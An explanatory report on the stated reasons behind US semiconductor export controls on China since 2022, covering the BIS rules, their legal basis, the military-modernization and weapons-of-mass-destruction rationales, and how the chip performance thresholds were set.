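# The official reasons for US semiconductor export controls since 2022

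## The rules and where their reasons are written

An export control is a law or regulation that forbids sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a government license. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to limit foreign access, above all China's, to the advanced computer chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and to the machines that make those chips. Officials have defended the controls as a way to slow China's military modernization, hinder work on weapons of mass destruction, avoid helping state surveillance and keep a technological lead. In later rules, they also cited dangers from the most advanced AI models. It is a separate question how much the controls were influenced by AI safety concerns, meaning concerns that highly capable AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse by anyone or through loss of human control.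 Any answer has to start with the documents officials published, which differ a good deal in detail and legal force.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the rules under the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations cover shipments out of the United States, onward shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers inside a foreign country. BIS handles civilian goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, while the State Department licenses most weapons. In *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a report for Congress, Fergusson and Kerr (2021) write that lawmakers have grappled for decades with how to balance national security and the competitiveness of US exporters.

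### How a rule is built

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) released on October 7, 2022 is the first of the series and a good example of how the rules are organized. It opens with a summary and a list of dates. In the preamble that follows, BIS describes the problem, gives its reasons and explains each change. The preamble ends with a standard sentence: "For the reasons stated in the preamble", the listed parts of the regulations "are amended as follows." The binding text comes after that sentence. The preamble itself is not binding, but it can help a company or a court interpret an unclear provision.

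The binding text changes several steps in the export process. A company that wants to ship an AI chip to Shanghai, for example, first looks for the chip on the Commerce Control List, where every entry has a code. The October 2022 rule created entry 3A090 for high-performance chips, 4A090 for computers that contain them and 3B090 for certain chipmaking equipment. Each entry gives the technical limits and a category of control, which is the official label for the type of concern. The company then checks whether that category requires a license for China. If it does, the company looks for an exception. BIS left only three narrow exceptions for these chips, covering servicing and replacement, US government agencies and some software. If none of them fits, the company applies for a license, and BIS judges the application under the rule's licensing policy.

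Besides listing items, BIS restricted exports by end use. An item that otherwise needs no license may need one if the exporter knows it will go into a Chinese supercomputer or an advanced chip factory. BIS also tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, a list of foreign parties that it considers a risk.

BIS placed the controls on chips and equipment in a category called regional stability, which covers a wide range of security and foreign policy concerns. Other categories, such as nuclear nonproliferation or missile technology, name the feared harm. A reader who looks only at the control list therefore learns that BIS saw some danger to US interests, but has to read the preamble to find out which. The United States also imposed the control unilaterally, without waiting for the international groups that agree on common lists. BIS promised to replace it if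 one of those groups adopted controls on the same technology.

BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, which meant refusing them unless the applicant showed good cause. In 2022 it kept case-by-case review, a milder policy that doesn't start from a refusal, for chipmaking equipment going to factories in China whose owners had their headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries. BIS expected the whole rule to bring in about 1,700 more license applications a year. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions.

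The technical limits for chips now rest on a measure called total processing performance (TPP). Pillsbury, a law firm, locates the definition in a technical note to entry 3A090. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an invented chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

1,000 × 16 = a TPP of 16,000

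Bit length matters because chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers also scores 16,000 TPP, so a maker gains nothing by quoting the chip's speed at low precision. TPP can also measure a whole data center. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule set an aggregate threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. That equals 750 of the invented chips.

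Total processing performance (TPP) measures only computing capacity. A chip has the same TPP in a hospital as in a weapons laboratory, and under the 2022 rule an exporter needed a license for either. The reasons in a preamble are mostly about particular uses, while the binding text mostly sorts exports by performance and destination, so each reason needs to be checked against the terms of the rules.

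### What the law allows, and what it lets BIS skip

BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Congress listed in section 4811 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50* the purposes for which the government should control exports:

- to keep items out of the spread of weapons of mass destruction or conventional weapons, destabilizing purchases of conventional weapons, terrorism, military programs that could threaten the United States or its allies, and deliberate disruption of critical infrastructure
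- to preserve the "qualitative military superiority" of the United States
- to strengthen the US defense industrial base
- to carry out US foreign policy, including the protection of human rights and the promotion of democracy
- to meet international commitments, including those made in multilateral export control groups
- to help US forces operate together with NATO and other close allies
- to keep national security controls focused on core technologies and other items that could pose a serious national security threat

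Congress attached limits to this list. The government is to use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the US economy, and only as far as necessary. Congress also declared that national security requires US leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. It said this leadership depends on US companies being able to compete abroad, and told the government to keep checking that controls do not damage that leadership. It warned that controls imposed by one country alone work less well on goods that buyers can easily get elsewhere. BIS may use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the section, which is a demanding requirement because some of those objectives conflict. The list does not include accidents with a dangerous technology, which gives drafters a legal reason to justify controls in terms of weapons, military programs or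 human rights.

Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer the important ones before the rule takes effect. Congress exempted export controls from that procedure in section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. The same sentence of the statute exempts them from the usual provisions for judicial review, under which a company could ask a court to strike down a rule as badly reasoned. The Export Control Reform Act has a separate process for "emerging and foundational" technologies that includes a comment period, but in October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) declined to use it for the chipmaking equipment, citing urgency. BIS also classed the rule as a military or foreign affairs function, which exempted it from the executive order that requires agencies to send major rules to the White House with estimates of costs and benefits.

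Some of the October 2022 provisions took effect on the day BIS released the rule, six days before it appeared in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. BIS took comments afterwards, with an initial deadline of December 12. It later gave the deadline as January 31, 2023, in its published FAQ. A rule issued this way is called an interim final rule. It binds at once or soon after publication, and the agency may revise it after reading the comments.

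There is no earlier proposal to compare with the final text, no published estimate of costs and benefits, and little prospect of a lawsuit in which government lawyers would have to defend the reasoning in detail. The preamble is therefore the main public statement of why BIS acted, and no outsider had challenged it before BIS published it.

### The main rules

Lawyers cite these rules by volume and page of the *Federal Register*, so 87 FR 62186 is volume 87, page 62186. The citations for the first three rules below come from a comment to BIS by the US chip industry's trade association (SIA, 2024). The page number of the latest rule comes from an investment newsletter article, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026).

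A foreign direct product rule puts goods made abroad under US licensing if their makers used certain US technology, software or equipment. BIS created new rules of this kind in 2022 and again in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). High-bandwidth memory is fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, and BIS set out checks for foundries in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them can run it. Country Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

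| Published | Citation | What the rule did |
|---|---|---|
| October 13, 2022 | 87 FR 62186 | Required licenses to send advanced chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment to China; added controls on supercomputers and advanced chip factories there |
| October 25, 2023 | 88 FR 73458 | Revised the technical limits for chips and extended the license requirement to more countries |
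| October 25, 2023 | 88 FR 73424 | Revised and widened the controls on chipmaking equipment |
| December 5, 2024 | 89 FR 96790 | Added more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory; created new foreign direct product rules |
| January 15, 2025 | 90 FR 4544 | The AI Diffusion rule: a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips and a control on some model weights; never enforced |
| January 16, 2025 | 90 FR 5298 | Made foundries and chip packagers presume that certain advanced chips need a license unless an approved or authorized company is involved |
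| January 15, 2026 | 91 FR 1684 | Moved some chips for China and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review |
| November 19, 2026 | 91 FR 74970 | Required licenses for chips going to data centers that supply much computing power to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau; added license requirements for five more countries; rescinded the AI Diffusion rule |

Seven of the eight rules are interim final rules. BIS issued the other, the January 2026 rule, directly as a final rule. BIS has also published corrections and small amendments, including an April 2026 rule that postponed a deadline for foundries (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

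In the last row, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS writes "Super Intelligence" (SI) where it used to write "artificial intelligence". An executive order required the change, and the new term does not refer to a new class of machine.

### Other places where officials give reasons

Apart from the regulations themselves, the documents with the most legal force are letters in which BIS tells a single company that particular exports now need a license. Under the October 2022 rule, only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, may give such notice, and BIS must confirm a spoken notice in writing within two working days. The letter binds the company that receives it, and outsiders usually learn of the letter, and of any reason in it, only if the company discloses it.

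Advisory opinions and published answers to common questions tell companies how BIS interprets its own rules. They do not change the rules, but an industry may follow one interpretation for years. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export. BIS repeated this advice in 2014, and data centers abroad could rely on it until the November 2026 rule narrowed it.

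BIS used its two October 2023 rules to answer comments on the 2022 rule, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) on the new rules. The replies are in the preambles and have the same standing as the rest of the preamble text. They can show more of BIS's thinking than an opening statement does, because BIS had to respond to particular objections.

Press releases, public briefings, speeches and testimony to Congress do not have the force of regulation. But officials speak more freely in these settings and sometimes give reasons that are missing from a rule's preamble, so the material is valuable evidence of a rule's purpose. BIS announced a briefing on the first rule in *Procedures for Access to the Public Briefing on Additional Export Controls* (2022) and held others after the rules of October 2023 and December 2024. In the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access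 to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS disclosed that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule of November 2026 and directed its release. The reasons BIS publishes under its own name may therefore come from another part of the government.

Under section 4821, the President must also notify one committee in each house of Congress before any change to the regulations and explain the "intent and rationale" of the change. The section does not require anyone to publish that explanation.

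## Military modernization

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put China's military modernization first among its reasons in October 2022 and cited it again in the main rules of 2023 and 2024. BIS argues that advanced chips make powerful AI and supercomputers possible, and that the Chinese military uses both. It also argues that the United States has to control sales to the whole country because nobody can reliably tell a military buyer from a civilian one.

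### The argument in the October 2022 preamble

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could easily show that AI programs and supercomputers depend on advanced chips, which process large amounts of data quickly. BIS also noted that China was rapidly developing exascale supercomputers (capable of at least a billion billion operations per second) and had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, though neither fact is specifically military.

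BIS then stated that China was already using such systems to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous military systems. Its examples were radar, signals intelligence, jamming and "cognitive" electronic warfare, in which software recognizes an unfamiliar enemy signal and works out a response. It also mentioned the design of weapons, including nuclear weapons. BIS described all of these as current uses but gave no source and identified no particular system or military unit. It was more cautious about chipmaking equipment, saying only that the machines can produce chips for military use.

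Military-civil fusion is China's policy of removing barriers between its civilian technology sector and its military. Many older US export controls applied only when a person knew that a sale or service would contribute to a forbidden use. If a civilian company in Shenzhen let a missile laboratory use its computers, an honest American supplier might never find out, and so would never have to apply for a license. BIS wrote that fusion had weakened the existing controls in this way, and it began requiring licenses even from people who could not determine the precise end use.

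In the preamble, BIS made that point only about Americans who help Chinese factories produce advanced chips. Thea Kendler, then the assistant secretary in charge of export administration, applied it more broadly at an advisory committee meeting on November 2. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), she said that the rules on chip factories and supercomputers covered every organization in China above the technical thresholds, whether or not it was on the Entity List. The two grounds she gave were military-civil fusion and the potential threat from "any use" of the technology. The second is much broader because it does not depend on who the buyer is.

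The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concrete reasons to doubt that it could check on buyers. US officials verify what happens to exported goods by visiting the companies that bought them, and China had been slow to allow such visits. On the same day as the chip rule, BIS announced a policy for these cases in a press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). If a government blocked a check for 60 days, BIS would put the company on its Unverified List, and after a further 60-day process it could move the company to the Entity List. Later that month, Alan Estevez, the under secretary who headed BIS, acknowledged at an event held by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the agency had one export control officer in Beijing, supported by analysts and other agencies (*A Conversation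 with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022).

The most specific evidence in the preamble concerns the 28 Chinese companies and institutes already on the Entity List. BIS had listed four of them in 2015 over supercomputers that it believed were part of nuclear explosive work, five in 2019 for their part in exascale computing and their military ties, and seven in 2021 for supporting the military, its modernization or weapons of mass destruction programs. BIS said only that the other 12 were of concern for the reasons in the rule.

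These listings are decent evidence that Chinese military programs use supercomputers. They are weaker evidence that the controls had to cover the rest of China, since BIS had already identified these organizations and could have tightened the terms for them alone. The case for covering all of China depends on the buyers BIS had not identified, and the preamble gives little evidence about them. For example, to justify requiring licenses to export Chinese chip designs to factories abroad, BIS cited a "historical precedent" of such chips ending up with the military but described no instance.

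### The August letters and the October briefings

BIS had widened its restrictions from military use to the whole of China before it published any of this reasoning. On August 26, 2022, the government told Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that it needed a license for any future export of its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia, according to Mayer Brown's *Changes to US Export Policy for Certain Advanced Computer Chips* (2022). Nvidia told investors that the government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would reach a "military end user" or serve a "military end use". Its rival AMD received a similar order for its MI250 chip but could still sell the weaker MI100, according to McGregor's *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (2022).

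BIS acted under section 744.21 of the export regulations, the rule on military end uses, according to Lowenstein Sandler's newsletter *Trade Matters* (2022). That section lets BIS impose a license requirement by letter when it finds an unacceptable risk of military use or diversion in any of six countries, including China. BIS used this power, which is aimed at military customers, to require a license for every customer in China, and it only had to find such a risk to do so.

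The government's public explanation was already broader than the one in the letters. A Commerce Department spokesperson, quoted by McGregor, said the government was keeping US technology out of China's military-civil fusion program, where it would serve military modernization, human rights abuses and "other malign activities". *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, treats the letters as a partial disclosure of a policy that the October rule then set out in full.

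Officials previewed that rule for reporters the day before its release. According to Nakashima, Whalen and Cadell, in *Biden administration clamps down on China's access to chip technology*, they said the technology was supporting China's military modernization and described the controls as limited to the chips, activities and organizations of greatest concern. One senior official conceded that the controls would lose effectiveness over time unless other countries joined. In the Bureau of Industry and Security press release the next day, Estevez described the aim as keeping sensitive technology with military applications away from China's "military, intelligence, and security services". Taken literally, that list of government bodies would not include an internet company training a translation program.

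In the October 13 briefing, *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule*, Kendler (2022) repeated the military uses of AI given in the preamble and added disinformation campaigns. Kendler also said the measures sought to keep "as large of a lead as possible" over competitors, a phrase from a speech by national security adviser Jake Sullivan. Kendler thus presented both keeping chips from an army and staying far ahead of a country as the purpose of the rule, although these are different goals. When asked how the agency had defined AI, Kendler said the controls depended on a chip's technical parameters, not on any definition of AI. Kendler would not confirm that the August letters existed, although the press release a week earlier had mentioned recent "company-specific restrictions" on chips for AI.

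### The aim in the 2023 and 2024 rules

In the summary that opens the October 2023 chip rule, the only aim the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) gave for its revisions was to further restrict China's ability to obtain technologies for modernizing its military in ways that threaten the United States and its allies. That sentence omits human rights, which the 2022 preamble had cited alongside military modernization. But BIS named surveillance again in the introduction and brought up repression in Xinjiang in its replies to comments.

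In the body of the 2023 rule, BIS also gave more attention to large AI models trained on the chips and listed their possible battlefield uses. It wrote that China wanted such models to help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. The feared harm is a change in the military balance, which could happen even if no American chip reached an army unit.

Kendler presented the update in November 2023 as a response to the use of US technology in China's military modernization, in remarks printed in the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, however, had told reporters in October that the rules would "significantly slow" China's development of the next generation of frontier AI, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily. Slowing China's frontier AI would slow its military AI,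 but it would also hold back work unrelated to the military.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the argument to high-bandwidth memory. BIS reasoned that advanced AI models and supercomputers need this memory and can enable advanced military and intelligence applications. It also listed offensive cyber operations, weapons development by non-experts and mass surveillance. Each component added to the controls is a step further from the weapon, so the case for controlling it depends more on what the finished computer is used for.

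In the same rule, BIS gave a military reason for holding back China's own chip industry. It wrote that the Chinese Communist Party wants a world-class military by 2049 and intends to build it through military-civil fusion. It added that Chinese state media had called chips the "main battlefield" of that strategy. BIS concluded that an "independent and controllable" Chinese chip industry, meaning one free of foreign suppliers, was a critical factor in the military goal, and it therefore widened the controls on chipmaking machines.

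BIS drew legal support from a passage in the Export Control Reform Act on items that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country. A factory that has never sold a chip to the army can still add to military potential, as can a good steel industry or a large supply of engineers. In 2022, military-civil fusion was a reason to worry that a civilian buyer might be hiding a military one. By December 2024, BIS was treating the civilian industry as part of the military effort, so it no longer had to find hidden military buyers. It instead relied mostly on Chinese statements of intent, which are easy to document but give little indication of how much the army gains.

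### Do Chinese weapons need advanced chips?

Most weapons do not use the newest chips. A commenter on the 2022 rule cited research finding that China's military systems rely primarily on older, less sophisticated chips made in China, so US controls would have limited effect on them. The commenter added that China could probably produce advanced chips for AI-driven systems if it needed them, although more slowly and at significant cost.

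The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted part of this in its October 2023 reply. It wrote that some Chinese weapons may not need the most advanced chips, but that these chips are critical for the most advanced weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, and for the supercomputers that help to design and produce weapons. It cited no source for the claim about missiles. It also did not respond there to the point about domestic production, though the December 2024 controls on chipmaking equipment address it in practice.

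The reply combines a claim about chips inside weapons with a claim about computers on the ground, and the controls fit the second claim better. Kendler explained at the public briefing that the 2022 limits applied only to chips that exceeded 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits (a TPP of 4,800) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Such fast links are useful mainly where many chips work together in a data center. In 2023 BIS exempted chips under 4,800 TPP that their makers neither design nor market for data centers. The chip controls therefore fit military planning, intelligence analysis and weapons design reasonably well, but they fit the electronics in a missile poorly.

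Estevez had spoken mostly about the electronics. At the CNAS event, he said the rule targeted chips for the best sensors, radar, precision guidance and seekers (the parts of a missile that find the target). The controls on chipmaking equipment are relevant to these chips because they cover Chinese factories making processors at 16 or 14 nanometers and below. Estevez said the rule did not restrict older chips, such as those in washing machines and car airbags. According to the commenter's research, most Chinese weapons use older chips.

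*Silicon Twist*, a study that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) released in June 2022, before the first rule came out, examined 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defense companies had published in 2020. It found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all of American design, and no public orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei's HiSilicon. This is good evidence that the Chinese military depends on American designs but weak evidence that it buys them in large numbers, since 97 chips would fill about a dozen servers at eight chips each. However, public contracts leave out whatever the military buys in secret.

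Later procurement records suggest that the Chinese military's demand for Nvidia chips continued after the controls. The business intelligence firm WireScreen found the A100, which required a license for export to China from 2022, in 177 procurement records, more than any other model in its data. The firm also reviewed some 3,800 records on high-end chips and computing from 2019 to 2025 and found military units trying to get Nvidia chips in about 500 of them, according to a New York Times report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls*. In January 2025 the logistics department of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, announced plans to buy a server with eight H100 chips, according to Exovera's *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips*.

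A tender is only a request, however. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* (2026) uses WireScreen's work to describe how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, sought chips through commercial firms. One supplier, Sitonholy, won a contract worth about $117,000, but The Wire China could not tell from the records whether it delivered. The Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy in 2024 for acquiring US items to support the PLA's modernization. According to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*, contracts that military-affiliated or blacklisted organizations gave to Nvidia's Chinese partners averaged about $250,000, and not all of them clearly involved Nvidia products.

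An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that it was silly to suppose the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" (graphics processing units), because China has more than enough domestic chips for every military use. Nvidia has an interest in looser controls, and the tenders cast some doubt on its claim. Buyers kept asking for restricted American hardware, often through intermediaries and sometimes without finding a supplier, so they presumably saw some advantage in it. That advantage may have been convenience, for example if their software already ran on Nvidia chips.

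In April 2026, two days before a House committee was due to discuss tighter restrictions, McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* used PLA procurement documents to argue for limits. It drew on CSET's continuing analysis of such documents, which includes a February 2026 report on thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The records show that military units want the restricted chips, which answers the objection that the military relies on older chips, at least for AI computing. They do not support the claim that advanced chips are critical to particular weapons, and they seldom show what a unit did with its chips.

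### From a military buyer to a whole country

The small size of these purchases makes it hard to say how wide the controls should be. An army that buys chips by the dozen can get them from a reseller or a friendly company, so a ban on named military buyers will not stop every purchase. CSET concluded in 2022 that controls on particular end users would probably not be enough, which supports BIS's case for covering the whole country. But if the army needs only a few servers, it will still get chips under a country-wide control. WireScreen found that the controls had caused failed tenders and supplier shortages without cutting off military access. Refusing a civilian company's order for thousands of chips does little to stop a military order for eight. Refusing the large order makes more sense if the worry is about large AI models, or about a general capacity that the military could draw on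 later.

A license requirement and a policy of refusal need different justifications. If exporters cannot tell who the real customer is, it is reasonable to make them ask the government, which has intelligence that they lack. This justifies a license requirement for all of China. A presumption of denial assumes that the government cannot identify the customer either. The Bureau of Industry and Security came close to saying so in 2023, when it told a commenter that military-civil fusion had made purely civilian transactions much harder for both officials and exporters to identify.

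BIS has often relied on being able to tell military buyers from civilian ones. It kept case-by-case review for chip factories in China with American or allied owners. In 2023 it created an exception for less powerful data-center chips and for some powerful chips made for other markets, such as consumer products. Companies could ship these chips to China without a license if they notified BIS in advance, BIS did not object within 25 days, and the chips were not for a military user or use. In January 2026 BIS moved some chips for China to case-by-case review. If military-civil fusion made every civilian buyer a possible front for the army, a ban on military use would offer little protection for these chips either. More likely, BIS was willing to risk some diversion of weaker chips but much less willing to risk it with the strongest ones. That policy is defensible, but it requires weighing risks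 against costs, and BIS has not published such an assessment.

A researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom the CNAS transcript names as John Bateman, asked Estevez whether BIS had considered that a rule meant to prevent military advances might hurt China's economy even more than its military. Estevez replied that this could be a consideration but that national security would override it, and he stressed that the rule covered few types of chip. The question was about the number of people affected, and a short list of chips can still affect every AI company in a country. Later in the conversation Estevez said that the United States was no longer trying to stay two generations ahead: "We're now just trying to keep ahead." That aim would give BIS good reason to refuse a civilian buyer even if it were certain that the chips would never reach the army. The military argument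 alone would justify such a refusal only if civilian progress in AI itself counted as military potential, as BIS came to argue about China's chip industry in 2024.

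## Weapons of mass destruction

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has made two arguments about weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022, it was worried that Chinese scientists were using supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions and missiles. In October 2023, BIS added that advanced AI models could improve the design of such weapons. Physicists who use simulations for their calculations must already understand the weapon, but an AI model might supply part of that understanding. The 2022 controls on Chinese supercomputers and on Americans who help Chinese chip factories are closely tied to the simulation argument.

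### From chips to simulated explosions

China's last announced nuclear test was in 1996, so its weapons designers have to rely heavily on computers to check a new design or an aging warhead. A simulation divides the weapon into many small cells and calculates how pressure, heat and motion change in each one from one instant to the next. Each result feeds into the next calculation, so small rounding errors can build up. Programmers therefore usually work in double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits.

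In the 2022 preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security stated that China was already using supercomputers and advanced chips to improve calculations for nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons and other missiles. It said it wanted to hold back Chinese chip factories because faster, more efficient chips can handle the data and calculations needed to model a nuclear explosion. Its one technical example was a new transistor design that makes chips up to 50 percent faster and naturally resistant to radiation, but the military use it named for those chips was in satellites, so the example has little bearing on warheads.

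The preamble's best evidence comes from the 2015 Entity List decision on supercomputers. In that decision, BIS wrote that China's National University of Defense Technology had built the TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 with American processors and circuit boards. BIS gave no source for its belief that both machines were used for "nuclear explosive activities", but it named the machines, the builder and the suspected use, which is more detail than it gave for most of its military claims.

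BIS also quoted an April 2021 forecast by the US intelligence agencies that China would "at least double the size of its nuclear stockpile" within a decade and field a nuclear triad, meaning weapons launched from land, sea and air. The agencies also described a growing missile force on higher alert. The forecast is a good reason to worry about China's arsenal, but it is about warheads and missiles, and a country can double its stockpile by making more copies of a design it has already tested. BIS connected the forecast to its controls in a single sentence, writing that the restricted machines produce chips that "can be used" in developing, producing or using such weapons, which would also be true of many older chips.

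All the examples BIS gave in 2022 were nuclear weapons or missiles. Chemical and biological weapons appear in the preamble only where BIS describes its legal powers.

### The supercomputer control

The control that best fits the simulation argument is in section 744.23 of the export regulations. BIS's 2022 version required a company to get a license if it knew that a chip or computer would go into a supercomputer in China, even if the item was not powerful enough to need a license otherwise. The same applied to items for maintaining or repairing such a machine. BIS allowed no license exceptions and reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, while it reviewed applications for chip factories with American or allied owners less strictly.

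BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops in double precision, or 200 petaflops in single precision (32 bits), within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of 400 racks of the size BIS gave as an example. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. BIS explained in 2023 that computers linked over long distances through the internet do not count. Excluding them makes sense for nuclear simulation, because the processors have to exchange results constantly.

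The definition of a supercomputer depends on size and speed, so a Chinese weather service with a large enough computer falls under the same control as a weapons laboratory. The control also depends on what the seller knows, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had criticized its older weapons controls for depending on knowledge in much the same way. One commenter pointed out that a Chinese computer center could pass an exporter's check and later become a supercomputer by adding parts from other suppliers. BIS replied that it expected exporters to weigh the information they received in the normal course of business, not to get a signed statement from every computer user in China.

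Another commenter warned that Chinese users could rent time on supercomputers in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shared this concern in 2023 and addressed remote access in its rule of November 2026. In the press release for that rule, BIS referred only to uses that "threaten U.S. national security" and did not mention weapons of mass destruction.

### Americans in Chinese chip factories

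BIS can restrict an American engineer's work on a Japanese etching machine at a chip factory in Wuhan, even if the machine contains no controlled American technology. In that case the export regulations do not cover the machine, and BIS cannot require a license for its sale. But since the early 1990s, BIS regulations have also limited the help that "U.S. persons" may give to foreign weapons programs. The term covers US companies, as well as citizens and permanent residents wherever they live.

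That older restriction generally applied only if the American knew about the weapons program. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that Americans also needed a license to ship items to certain Chinese chip factories, arrange such shipments or service equipment there, even if the items were outside the export regulations. The restriction covered factories making any of the following:

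- processors at 16 or 14 nanometers and below, or with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors
- NAND flash memory, the kind that stores data in phones, with 128 layers or more
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometers or less

Americans also needed a license for many kinds of chipmaking equipment if they could not tell whether a factory met these criteria. For the most sensitive machines, they needed a license regardless of what the factory made.

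Congress has given BIS less power over Americans' activities than over goods. According to BIS's October 2022 summary, the Export Control Reform Act provided for control of Americans' activities related to nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, plants that make chemical weapon ingredients, foreign maritime nuclear projects and foreign military intelligence services. The list does not include conventional military modernization, surveillance of citizens or a technological lead. To keep Americans from servicing foreign machines in Chinese chip factories, BIS had to connect that work to something on the list, and it chose weapons of mass destruction.

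The binding text connects the listed activities only loosely to weapons of mass destruction. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) informed Americans that these activities "could involve" support for such weapons. When a commenter questioned the scope of that phrase, BIS replied in October 2023 that some of the activities may have nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction, but that there was a "significant possibility" that they would. An American who thought a particular job was harmless could explain why in a license application. BIS reviewed most of these applications under a presumption of denial, so the applicant had to prove that the work was safe, and BIS did not have to show that the factory had any link to a weapon.

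Another commenter asked why someone who knew of no forbidden activity should need a license because of a BIS theory. BIS answered that China's use of chips in weapons-related work justified a stronger duty to check for such activity. That answer is reasonable for a factory with suspicious customers but less convincing for one that makes phone memory, which BIS treated the same way.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) responds to a comment that no ally had told its citizens that helping an advanced Chinese chip factory could in itself support weapons of mass destruction. BIS did not defend the connection in its reply, but said it had revised the control so as not to "unduly" undermine Americans' ability to work for companies based in the United States and closely allied countries. This change is hard to explain by the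 danger of nuclear weapons alone, because the factory gets the same help whichever company employs the engineer. BIS may have expected allied governments to supervise their own companies, or it may have wanted to let those companies keep their American staff.

The 2022 rule also had no matching restriction on Americans who help with Chinese supercomputers, as the commenter who raised remote access pointed out. The older restriction still applied to anyone who knew of a weapons program. But the simulation argument applies mainly to supercomputers, and a memory chip factory is several steps further from a warhead. BIS had wider aims for the chip factories, and the weapons argument let it restrict machines that its other controls could not. The danger may still be real, but the law required BIS to cite one of the listed purposes, so the wording of this control is weak evidence of how much officials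 worried about nuclear weapons.

### What the chip limit was built to catch

BIS did not need the weapons argument to control the chips themselves, and their technical limits are a better guide to what it had in mind. A chip needed a license only if it reached both 2022 limits, a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 and links of 600 gigabytes per second. If it worked at several precisions, its highest score counted. For Nvidia's A100, the scores, based on the speeds Nvidia publishes, are:

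| Type of arithmetic on the A100 | Trillion operations per second | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 624 | 8 | 4,992 |
| 16-bit | 312 | 16 | 4,992 |
| Double precision, on the chip's specialized matrix units | 19.5 | 64 | 1,248 |
| Double precision, on its ordinary units | 9.7 | 64 | 621 |

The A100 exceeds the limit by 4 percent, and only because of its speed at low precision, which is what AI training mostly needs. In double precision it scores about a quarter of the limit. Nvidia lists the speed of the A100's links to other chips as 600 gigabytes per second, which is exactly the other limit. BIS appears to have set both limits with the A100 in mind.

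The formula also counts the double-precision arithmetic used in physics simulation, with one 64-bit operation counting as much as four 16-bit operations. A chip can reach a TPP of 4,800 on double precision alone if it performs 75 trillion such operations per second, nearly four times the A100's maximum. AMD rates its MI250, the subject of one of the August 2022 letters, at 90.5 trillion, which gives a TPP of 5,792.

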